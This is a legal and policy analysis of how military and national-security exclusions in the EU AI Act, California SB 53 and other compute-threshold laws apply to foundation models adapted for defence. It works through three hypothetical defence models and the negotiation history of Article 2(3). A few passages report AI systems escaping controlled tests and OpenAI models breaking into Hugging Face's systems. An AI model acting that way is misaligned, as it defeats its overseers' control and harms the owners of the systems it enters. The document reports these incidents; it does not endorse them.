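# Military and national-security exclusions in AI laws that use compute thresholds

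## Compute thresholds, defence adaptation and the ways a law can leave it out

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government, South Korea and several US states have put special duties on those who train the largest of these models. Each used the amount of computation that goes into training to decide which models count as large. A company whose model exceeds the threshold must report, test or publish things that other companies need not.

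Most of these laws also exclude some military or national-security activity. The exclusions and the compute thresholds both become relevant when armed forces adopt a foundation model, which they already do. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes commercial AI laboratories fine-tuning their general models on military data, which means training them further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It also cites two contractors. Primer advertised a platform that generates targeting reports from open-source intelligence, and Scale AI pitched an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. Such work is called defence adaptation, the further training or configuration of an existing foundation model for military or intelligence use.

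### What a threshold counts

An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is the total number of operations used in training above which a law's duties begin.

| Law | Threshold (total training operations) | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
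| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 | Report training plans, test results and protection of the model to the federal government |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | 10^26, set by decree | Identify, assess and reduce risks; maintain a system for managing them |

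Because of the tenfold gap, a model trained with 5×10^25 operations triggers the EU duties but falls below every other threshold in the table. The US order also had a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Illinois has since joined the group. Its law is modelled on those of California and New York and covers models with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large training runs (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

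Some accounts wrongly give the threshold as a speed instead of a total number of operations. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), for example, puts the Korean threshold at 10^26 operations per second. The mistake is easy to make because FLOPS, with a capital S, usually measures how fast a computer runs, and because the 2023 US order included a separate figure of 10^20 operations per second for the capacity of computing clusters. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. It would have to be a million times faster to perform them in one second. Nobody has built such a machine, so a threshold of 10^26 operations per second would cover no one.

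Legislators had practical reasons to count operations. A developer can estimate the total from the size of the model and the quantity of data before training starts, and so know whether the duties will apply. The EU Act relies on this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. A compute threshold also spares small firms, which cannot pay for training on that scale. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Californian law focuses for now on well-resourced companies at the frontier of AI development. A capability test would address legislators' concerns more directly, but somebody has to design it and run it on a model that already exists. The Legislative Analyst’s Office (2026) described a proposed Californian measure under which a new state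 commission would define a capability threshold.

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that more computation brings more capability, and more risk with it. Khlaaf and colleagues call that correlation false, and point out that developers can build equally capable replicas of existing large models with far less computation. The recitals of the EU Act make the weaker claim that total computation is one of several approximations of capability. Even that claim is especially questionable for models adapted for defence, because fine-tuning can turn a general model towards military work while adding almost nothing to the total.

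### What a developer must do above the line

The simplest duty is notification, which means the developer tells a public authority that the model exists or soon will. The 2023 US order also required the developer to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and how it protected them. Evaluation is a more demanding duty. The EU Act requires testing of the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

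California lets companies decide more of the method themselves. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risk. Orrick summarises catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed factors, such as a model giving expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

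A legislature worried about military secrets has milder options than an exclusion. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The California Legislature exempted both kinds of report from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact their published reports to protect national security if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

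These duties exist largely to produce information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the Californian law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy: companies disclose their practices, and government bodies check those disclosures. When a defence model falls outside such a law, nobody collects this evidence about it unless a defence ministry does so separately.

### Three defence models

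This section compares laws using three hypothetical cases that share a commercial base model, which took 3×10^26 operations to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 5×10^13 operations, or 3×10^26.

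In the contractor adaptation, a defence contractor takes this model, which another company trained and released, and fine-tunes it on five billion tokens of military text, perhaps 40,000 books' worth. That adds 3×10^22 operations, or 0.01% of the original total. The cluster described above would finish the fine-tuning in five minutes.

In the developer adaptation, the original developer makes a defence version of its commercial model. Training on 500 billion more tokens adds 3×10^24 operations, 1% of the original training compute, which brings the total to 3.03×10^26.

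The developer of the defence-only model trains it from the start for a defence ministry, on 20 trillion tokens, rather than adapting a commercial model, and never sells it to anyone else. At the same size, training takes 1.2×10^26 operations. That is twelve times the European threshold but only a fifth above the other thresholds of 10^26, so a developer who cut the computation by a little more than a sixth would bring the model below them.

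### Four ways out of a law

A purpose exclusion exempts a system from the law based on its use. If the developer in the second case sells one version to hospitals and another to an army, a purpose exclusion can exempt the army's version but not the hospitals'. Whether the law covers a model that serves both depends on how the clause is worded.

An actor exclusion exempts a body, such as a defence ministry, whatever the body does. It works well for the defence-only model if the ministry trains the model itself. It does not cover a private contractor working for the ministry unless the drafter adds suppliers to the exclusion.

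A risk-definition exclusion keeps the developer subject to the law but removes some risks from those it must assess and report. The developer still publishes its framework and reports incidents, but it can leave out, for example, harm that a government lawfully causes with the model. This kind of exclusion is the hardest to notice from outside because the documents still appear on time and don't show which risks the developer had no duty to consider.

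The remaining route is non-coverage, where the law does not apply because the activity falls outside its ordinary definitions. This requires no clause about defence. To distinguish non-coverage from an exclusion, one can imagine the same activity with a civilian customer instead of the army. If the law would then impose duties, an exclusion was removing them; otherwise, the activity was never covered.

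Adapting the model does not bring the duties back. The contractor's own 3×10^22 operations are about 1/3,300 of the 10^26 threshold and 1/330 of the European one. A hospital group that fine-tuned the same model with the same amount of compute would be in the same position. Even if legislators deleted every military clause, the contractor would still have no duties under the threshold.

Counting the original training along with the fine-tuning may not avoid this result. California counts both, as Orrick notes, which puts the contractor's model above the threshold at 3.0003×10^26 operations. But the contractor may still not be covered, because the duties fall on a frontier developer, a person who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations of their own. The EU reaches a similar result. Under Commission guidance, whoever modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only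 if the change uses more than a third of the original computation. Under both laws the original developer keeps its duties for the base model, but nobody acquires a threshold duty to examine the version that soldiers use, which is the one most likely to differ from what the base developer tested.

When the developer does the adaptation, however, one company has done all the training and its total compute exceeds every threshold in the table, so a military clause can make a real difference. It is unclear whether an extra 1% of training creates anything that the law treats as new. California requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a small military fine-tune might be neither.

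### When there is no duty to exclude

These cases assume a large base model so that its developer has duties to lose. Many real models may not be that large. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's explanation that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of capability.

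The figure appears to cover all of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that it includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10^26. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a much higher number, placing leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Both statements can be true if a few flagship models used far more compute than the rest. Kaplan's statement deserves more weight for Claude because Anthropic knows how much compute it used, and because Sacks was arguing against a proposed threshold, which looks lower when estimates of frontier compute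 are higher.

Suppose a commercial base model took 8×10^25 operations to train, and a defence version with 1% more training brings the total to 8.08×10^25. Under a law with a 10^26 threshold, neither version triggers any duty, so a military exclusion makes no difference. Both versions are at about eight times the EU Act's threshold of 10^25, so the wording of its exclusion may decide whether the duties apply to the defence version. The same military exclusion therefore affects more models in a law with a low threshold than in one with a high threshold.

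Khlaaf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the US order in 2024. They argued that its threshold of 10^26 operations "effectively" exempted military uses of foundation models from the order's reporting rules. Almost no model had passed that threshold at the time. The reason models fall below it has partly changed since, because by 2026 some developers could build leading models with less compute.

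### Deliberate or oversight

For each law, it helps to ask separately whether the drafters meant to exclude defence, whether they foresaw the effect on adapted foundation models, and whether they kept the clause after someone had pointed that effect out. Asking only whether an exclusion was deliberate or an oversight combines these questions, even though drafters can intend a clause without foreseeing all its consequences.

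A law's wording often shows whether its drafters meant to exclude defence. A clause that names military or defence purposes leaves little doubt that they did. A clause on lawful government activity is less clear, because the drafters may have had the police or public health agencies in mind. A compute threshold with no such clause is not evidence of any intention about defence.

The wording of a law helps much less in judging what its drafters foresaw. The main evidence for that is the drafting record, which includes successive versions of the text, committee reports and what negotiators said at the time. Dates matter too, since drafters who settled a military clause before foundation models became prominent probably had other systems in mind. In California, for example, a State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes a power for the Attorney General to update the definition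 of a "large developer" as technology advanced. The enacted law instead has the Department of Technology review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. Both versions show that legislators expected the definitions to become outdated, but neither shows that they had considered a contractor that fine-tunes a model for military use.

Later amendments bear on the third question only if the drafters knew of the criticism and had an occasion to act on it. *Mind the Gap* appeared in October 2024, before South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that December and almost a year before California enacted SB 53. The criticism was therefore public before either law passed, but that does not prove that the drafters had read it. The paper also criticised the compute threshold and the US order, not the military clauses of other laws. California had a clearer occasion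 to act in November 2026, when it published recommendations for strengthening its AI safety laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), these include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing through every stage of training and deployment. If legislators take up the proposals, they will have to decide again whom the law covers.

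## The EU AI Act: what Article 2(3) excludes and what it leaves covered

The EU AI Act's military exclusion, in Article 2(3), is broad, but its main clause names only AI systems, the working products that people use. The duties that begin at 10^25 operations apply to providers of models, meaning those who develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Lawyers can therefore argue that a company still has those duties for a model it builds only for an army.

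The scope of the Article 2(3) exclusion has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on model providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. Legal experts still doubt how far the new powers extend, as *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported after models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got out of controlled tests and into real-world systems.

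### Article 2(3), clause by clause

Article 2(3) first excludes areas "outside the scope of Union law" from the Act. This exclusion changes little, because the EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, so a regulation could not reach those areas anyway. The paragraph does not list the areas, and defence is not clearly one of them, since the Treaty on European Union has a chapter on a common defence policy.

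Under the same sentence, the Act must not "in any event" affect the Member States' competences (their legal powers) concerning national security, whatever kind of body a State entrusts with the work. The clause can therefore protect a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. It repeats a limit in the treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each Member State. Unlike the clauses that follow, it mentions neither AI systems nor defence.

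The main exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems "where and in so far" as suppliers market them, or anyone uses them, exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It depends on purpose and expressly applies regardless of the type of entity. If a defence ministry runs a hospital that treats civilians, the hospital's diagnostic software is not exempt merely because the ministry owns it. A private company that supplies only armies benefits as fully as a ministry would. The clause covers use "with or without modification", which includes an officer's use of an ordinary commercial chatbot to plan an operation.

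Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and users outside the EU when their system's output is used there. Without an exception, an American agency that ran a threat-assessment system in Virginia and sent the results to a European army could come under the Act. The last clause of Article 2(3) prevents this if the recipients use the output exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

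Article 2(3) still has its 2024 wording. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Among other changes, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. In Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, it replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 and added a paragraph 13 on overlaps with product-safety law. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no changes to paragraph 3. This is only weak evidence that legislators were content with the military exclusion, because the omnibus was meant to simplify the rules and none of its 47 recitals mentions military use.

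### Systems with military and civilian uses

Many AI products have both military and civilian customers, and Article 2(3) deals with them only through the words "exclusively" and "in so far". Recitals, the explanatory statements at the front of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Recital 24, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* prints beside the article, goes further than the article and explains how the exclusion applies in four situations.

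| Situation | Position under Recital 24 |
|---|---|
| A company markets a system only for military, defence or national-security purposes | Outside the Act |
| A company markets a system for both military and civilian purposes | Inside the Act. The company must comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
| A company markets a system for civilian purposes and an army uses it | The army's use is outside the Act |
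| Somebody uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily | Inside the Act. Whoever makes the civilian use must ensure compliance, unless the system already complies |

Whether the Act covers a system depends on what people do with it, so the same product can be covered when a company sells it and excluded when a soldier uses it. The rule on mixed purposes shows that having a military purpose is not enough to exclude a system, though the recital's opening sentence might suggest otherwise because it leaves out the word "exclusively".

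The Act covers police work because the recital treats law enforcement and public security as civilian purposes. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, which is very close to national security. If a police force and an intelligence service use the same program to look for people planning attacks, the Act covers the police force's use but not the intelligence service's. A supplier that sells to both must comply with the Act.

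Recital 24 also gives reasons for the exclusion. For military and defence purposes, it cites the treaty and public international law, which it calls the more appropriate framework for systems involved in lethal force. For national security, it cites the Member States' sole responsibility and the operational needs of national-security work. These reasons would apply equally well to a model, but the recital, like the article's main clause, refers only to systems.

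### Does the exclusion reach models?

The Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a set of weights on a defence ministry's servers is a model, and the chat program analysts use to query it is a system. The compute-based duties in Articles 51 to 55 concern the model.

On a literal reading, Article 2(3) excludes an AI system, such as a chat program, but not the model weights it runs on. The neighbouring paragraphs support this reading. Article 2(6) excludes "AI systems or AI models" that exist only for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing on "AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market, so the drafters evidently knew how to exclude models when they wanted to. Oddly, on this reading, the Act expressly excludes a model that a defence laboratory builds purely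 for science, but not one that the same laboratory uses to help plan operations.

Like the military clause, Article 2(12), on open-source software, excludes "AI systems" without mentioning models. In Article 2(12) the term means systems only, because Articles 53 and 54 contain a separate, narrower exemption for open-source models, which a provider loses if the model presents systemic risk. This is an argument for reading "AI systems" the same way in the military clause. The drafters wrote no separate provision for military models.

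A provider cannot easily avoid the literal reading by building the model into a military product. Under Recital 97, the model rules still apply when a model is part of a system, and a model also counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and then markets that system or puts it into service.

If the literal reading is right, the developer of the defence-only model has every duty that begins at 10^25 operations. These include giving notice around the time it plans the training run and protecting the weights against theft. The developer also has the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, including publishing a summary of the training data.

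Many lawyers would resist the literal reading because it would require a ministry to publish a summary of the intelligence reports used to train its model, and a ministry would hardly agree to that. The purposive reading starts from the clause on national security, which limits the whole Regulation and not only its rules on systems. If the Commission demanded documentation for an intelligence service's model, tested it and ordered changes, it would be taking part in decisions about how a State protects itself, which the treaty reserves to the State. It would also be strange to exempt a finished targeting system while supervising the model inside it. The Act's stated purpose is to improve the internal market, in which a secret model plays little part.

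The purposive reading also has textual support. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to models being "put into service", but the Act defines that term only for systems. Because the drafting is this loose, it is risky to draw a firm conclusion from the absence of the word "models" in Article 2(3).

The national-security clause is narrow. It protects Member States, so a company could not rely on it for a model it supplies to a ministry outside the EU. It mentions national security but not defence, which the main exclusion treats as a separate purpose. A model that schedules repairs for army lorries serves defence, but its link to national security is weak. The clause also removes a duty only where that duty would affect a State's competence. A duty to protect model weights from theft helps a State more than it hinders it. Even a duty to notify might be acceptable to a State, since Article 78 requires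 the Commission to protect confidential information, including where public safety and security are at stake. How many duties a State can remove by invoking national security depends partly on EU court rulings.

The European Commission's main guidance on models does not resolve whether the exclusion covers them. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, explain who must comply and when, but do not mention military use, defence or national security. In its online questions and answers about the Act, the Commission says that "AI systems" designed exclusively for those purposes are exempt, whereas the previous sentence, on research, refers to an "AI system or model". This wording follows the Act's distinction between systems and models, but a short public summary is weak evidence of a considered position. Only the EU's Court of Justice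 can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will have to take a view first because it alone enforces the obligations for models.

The literal reading fits the text better. There is also little reason to depart from it when a company sells the same model to hospitals and to an army, because the company owes the duties through its civilian sales. The purposive reading is more convincing when a Member State commissions a model for its own security services. A court could accept that reading in such a case without holding that Article 2(3) excludes military models in general.

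### Models that nobody sells

The dispute arises only if the Act would otherwise cover the model, which requires that someone has placed it on the market. The Act defines this as the first supply of the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Act also covers AI systems that providers put into service, which includes supplying a system for their own use, but it has no equivalent provision for models. A ministry that trains a model itself and never releases it outside the ministry therefore seems to fall outside the model rules even without the military exclusion.

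According to the European Commission's frequently asked questions, internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market at least when the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties on the EU market, or when it affects the rights of natural persons in the Union. A model that sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence service plainly affects people's rights, but it is harder to describe the work as a commercial activity, which is also part of the definition. The guidance does not explain how a public body's internal use would meet that requirement.

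*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house. The warning was prompted by a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls the Act's application to internal use an open question. It suggests that the Act covers internal use once it begins, but not the development work before it, and that systems or models that exist solely for scientific research are exempt. California's law, by contrast, expressly covers internal use.

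When a ministry gets a model from a company, the legal duties may depend on whether it bought the model or commissioned it, so two identical models could be treated differently. The guidelines list copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market. A company that develops a model on its own account and delivers it to a ministry is therefore the provider, even if the ministry is its only customer. But if the ministry has the model developed on its behalf, the ministry takes the place of the provider and owes duties only if it then puts the model on the market.

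### The contractor and the one-third rule

The contractor in the first running example uses 3×10^22 operations to fine-tune a commercial model and builds it into a product for an army. Article 2(3) exempts the product from the Act's rules on systems. The exclusion matters here because a civilian company that built a comparable product for the police might have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it is put on the market.

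The Act places its model duties on providers, but it does not define when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. In its guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change. The base model took 3×10^26 operations to train, so the threshold is 10^26. To exceed it, the contractor would need to train on roughly 17 trillion tokens of military text instead of five billion.

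If a contractor cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, and that model has systemic risk, the contractor uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 operations. That is about 3.3×10^24, or 110 times what the contractor spent. Even the 3×10^24 operations in the second running example would fall just short of this threshold if an outside company had spent them.

The Commission set the line as a fraction because larger models need more computation for a given modification, so a fixed number would treat small and large models differently. It also reasoned that the modifier should have duties of its own because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. It acknowledged that few modifications currently cross the line. For defence work, the one-third line has the same weakness as the compute thresholds,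 since fine-tuning with little compute can change a model a great deal. But the figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small but drastic modification as significant.

Two details in the guidelines could change the contractor's position. First, some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without handing over the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so the original developer might count as the modifier. Second, some developers clearly forbid any use of their models in the EU. If a contractor nevertheless builds such a model into a system and puts that system into service there, then under the guidelines the contractor counts as the provider of the whole model, however little it added. It would then have the full set of duties for 3×10^26 operations, unless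 Article 2(3) removed them.

### The developer's own defence version

The original developer has less room to avoid the Act's obligations. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the first large training run as part of that model's lifecycle, whatever the provider calls the result. A defence version with 1% more training is therefore not a new model, and the developer need not notify the Commission again. However, the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, which on a literal reading includes the defence version.

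California's law leaves this point uncertain. The EU's rule extends coverage, because the existing duties continue to apply when the model is put to military use. It can also delay those duties, because providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A defence version released in 2026 might share that extra time if it is derived from one of those models.

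Incident reporting is the hardest case for the literal reading. Under the guidelines, reportable incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, and malfunctions that lead to deaths or serious damage to property. If the defence version failed during an operation and killed bystanders, the developer might have to tell the Commission about events that its military customer had classified. Even when nothing is classified, it is unclear exactly which incidents must be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

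A court could avoid the conflict by using the national-security clause to exempt particular reports while leaving the developer's other duties in place, such as evaluating the commercial model and securing its weights. This would be a modest use of the purposive reading. Most of what the Commission learned about the commercial model would also help it understand the defence version.

### The model built only for defence

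Both uncertainties affect the defence-only model. If a ministry commissioned the model and uses it only internally, the Act probably does not cover it, though the Commission's broad view of internal use could change that. If a company developed the model and sold it to the ministry, the company has placed it on the market, and coverage depends on whether Article 2(3) is read literally or purposively. The same company would clearly owe the duties if its customer were civilian, so under the purposive reading the exclusion is what removes them.

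The model duties also do not apply to a model that falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, but the model must also be competent at a wide range of tasks. The guidelines' examples of models outside the definition include one that only transcribes speech and one that only models physical systems. By the same reasoning, the duties would not apply to a very large model that only tracked missiles on radar, whoever bought it. The defence-only model in the running example is a foundation model trained on broad data, so it falls within the definition.

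The developer could also contest the classification under Article 52(2), which lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite crossing 10^25. The Act describes systemic risk partly in terms of a model's reach and its capacity to spread harm "at scale across the value chain", and a model with a single customer has almost no value chain. But under the guidelines, providers are expected to argue mainly from capabilities and cannot rely on protective measures. The developer would also have to make its case when notifying the Commission, which would reveal the model's existence to it.

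### Military systems that move into civilian use

Under Recital 24, anyone can bring a military system into civilian use as long as they make it comply with the Act at that point. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) interviewed several critics of this timing, including Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi. Ajanovic argued that an assessment at that point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the models, or what assumptions they built in.

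Ajanovic expects such transfers to be common, because police forces and other authorities keep asking for adapted military tools. For instance, surveillance technology made to detect terrorists is later used to monitor street activists. The Israeli military's Unit 8200 has used facial recognition software from the company Corsight to help identify potential targets. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX fears the consequences of misidentification once such systems spread to less controlled settings.

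Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify agreed that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act, but disagreed that such systems are ungoverned before then. Defence suppliers already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards, which Gambula called "de facto mandatory". European defence bodies also have their own guidance. Slijper doubted that this was enough, since military systems keep changing and somebody would have to monitor them continuously to check that they still met civilian requirements.

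Gambula answers the charge that military AI is ungoverned, but does not fully answer Ajanovic. A procurement officer checks whether a system works in the field and fits with other equipment. That check need not show whether the training data represented civilians fairly or whether the developer collected it lawfully. The recital also makes whoever uses the system for the new purpose responsible for compliance. That user may be a police force that has never seen the training data and has no right to demand it from the army or its supplier.

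Besliu describes projects in which such a transfer would be hard to trace. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, has put €18 million into FaRADAI, whose participants include the German company HENSOLDT, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, in which the Spanish company Indra leads work on automated management of cyber incidents. Both companies also develop technology with civilian applications. HENSOLDT said that neither its mission computers nor its military sensors had gone into civilian use. No EU institution tracks the systems after the projects end, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund's role ends with research and development.

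The 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in listed fields such as policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. A police force that adopted a military surveillance system today would have to comply with the Act's bans, including the one on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, but would not yet have to put the system through a conformity assessment.

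For foundation models, the literal reading of Article 2(3) would answer part of Ajanovic's objection. The provider of a model inside a military system would have had to document the model's training and testing from the start, and the Commission could request those records when the system reached civilian users. Under the purposive reading, a model that a State commissioned for its security services could enter civilian use without such records.

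## The EU AI Act: how the military exclusion was negotiated

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, excluded AI systems made for military purposes but did not mention national security. National governments widened the exclusion over the next three years, despite opposition from the European Parliament. Negotiators added the duties for large models separately, and mostly later. The governments' explanatory notes from the main stages of the negotiations do not discuss how the military exclusion would apply to those models.

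### How the wording changed

EU laws like the AI Act begin with a Commission proposal. The Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet, each adopt a position on it, and the three institutions then settle their differences in meetings called trilogues. Inside the Council, the country holding the six-month Presidency drafts compromise texts, which the member countries' ambassadors approve.

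| Version | What it excluded |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" |
| Slovenian Presidency draft, November 2021 | AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes" |
| Council position, December 2022 | AI systems, in so far as they serve "activities concerning military, defence or national security, regardless of the type of entity" |
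| Parliament position, June 2023 | The same as the Commission proposal |
| Spanish Presidency compromise, November 2023 | Military and defence activities as in the Council position, with a separate passage on the States' powers over public or national security |
| Final Act, 2024 | AI systems, in so far as they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" |

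A recital narrowed the Commission's exclusion to military uses that fell under the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy, as ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* points out. ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is an advocacy group in The Hague. A national army buying software for its own purposes might not have qualified for the exclusion, because each country's defence policy is distinct from the EU's common one.

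Slovenia added national security to the exclusion after 18 governments had sent in written comments, according to a Council of the European Union progress report. The report does not identify the governments that asked for the change. Slovenia explained the change in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a title the Council reused for its later papers on the Act. Slovenia relied on the treaty rule that national security is the sole responsibility of each State. It also dropped the link to the common foreign policy and introduced the argument from public international law that is now in Recital 24.

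The Czech Presidency rewrote the exclusion of military use in 2022, moving it from a paragraph of its own into Article 2(3). According to the Council's paper of 19 October 2022, the move was meant to match Article 1, which lists what the Act regulates. The position that ministers adopted in December, printed in the Council's paper of 25 November 2022, removed the word "exclusively" and extended the exclusion to private companies and to systems used "with or without modification". A recital already dealt with military use of civilian products, so governments foresaw armies adapting them.

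Parliament kept the Commission's sentence. Negotiators failed to settle the Act's scope at a trilogue in early October 2023. Spain, which then held the Council Presidency, suggested two compromises in a Council paper of 17 October. One was a short statement, close to the treaty's wording, that the Act did not affect member states' responsibility for defence and national security. The other kept the Council's exclusion for defence and softened only the part on national security.

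Spain then developed the softer wording. According to the Council's paper of 24 November 2023, Spain told governments that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept their text on national security. Spain left the part on military and defence activities identical to the Council's position. Because the dispute was about national security, negotiators had little reason to re-examine the military part.

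The institutions reached a deal on 8 December after more than 37 hours of talks, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe. The Council's announcement described an exclusion for systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, and mentioned national security only as a power of the member states. The final text puts military, defence and national security purposes in the same exclusion. Either the announcement was imprecise or negotiators widened the exclusion while finishing the text, although a source told Agence Europe that there were few last-minute changes. The word "exclusively", which Parliament's version had kept, is also back in the final text.

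### Who wanted the wider clause

The best evidence about individual governments is in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), for which the journalism group Investigate Europe analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the ambassadors. According to the minutes for 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting.

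The minutes are good evidence that France defended the wide clause, but not that France proposed it. National security had been in the Council's draft for a year by then, and the ambassadors unanimously approved the whole text that day. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exclusion to "a number of Member States" without singling out France. A source in the Parliament who took part in the talks told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over the clause was one of the toughest, "and we lost it".

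Most of what the reporters found concerns policing and surveillance. In November 2023, for example, France wanted police to remain able to search for people by visible signs of religious or political belief if those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. French diplomats also warned that companies might move abroad if the Act restricted such technologies too much. None of the uses in the investigation involves a weapon or a foundation model adapted for an army. The French government did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

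### The objections and the governments' answers

ECNL wrote its paper in response to the Slovenian draft, and EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups endorsed the paper. ECNL's main objection was that nobody can know in advance that a product will serve only national security. It cited NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which was nominally a national-security tool but which police forces allegedly also used. ECNL also feared that governments would invoke national security to bring back banned systems. It saw little need for the exclusion because the Act mostly required systems to be accurate, robust and secure, which matters even more when the stakes are high.

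ECNL criticised the military exclusion because the EU treaties do not define "military purposes". It asked whether the term covered a peacekeeping mission that used software to identify people at a distance, or a company that developed a system on its own initiative and marketed it only to armies. ECNL proposed excluding only operations that military forces carry out under the common foreign and security policy. Under its proposal, any national-security exemption would have left EU law in force wherever it already applied.

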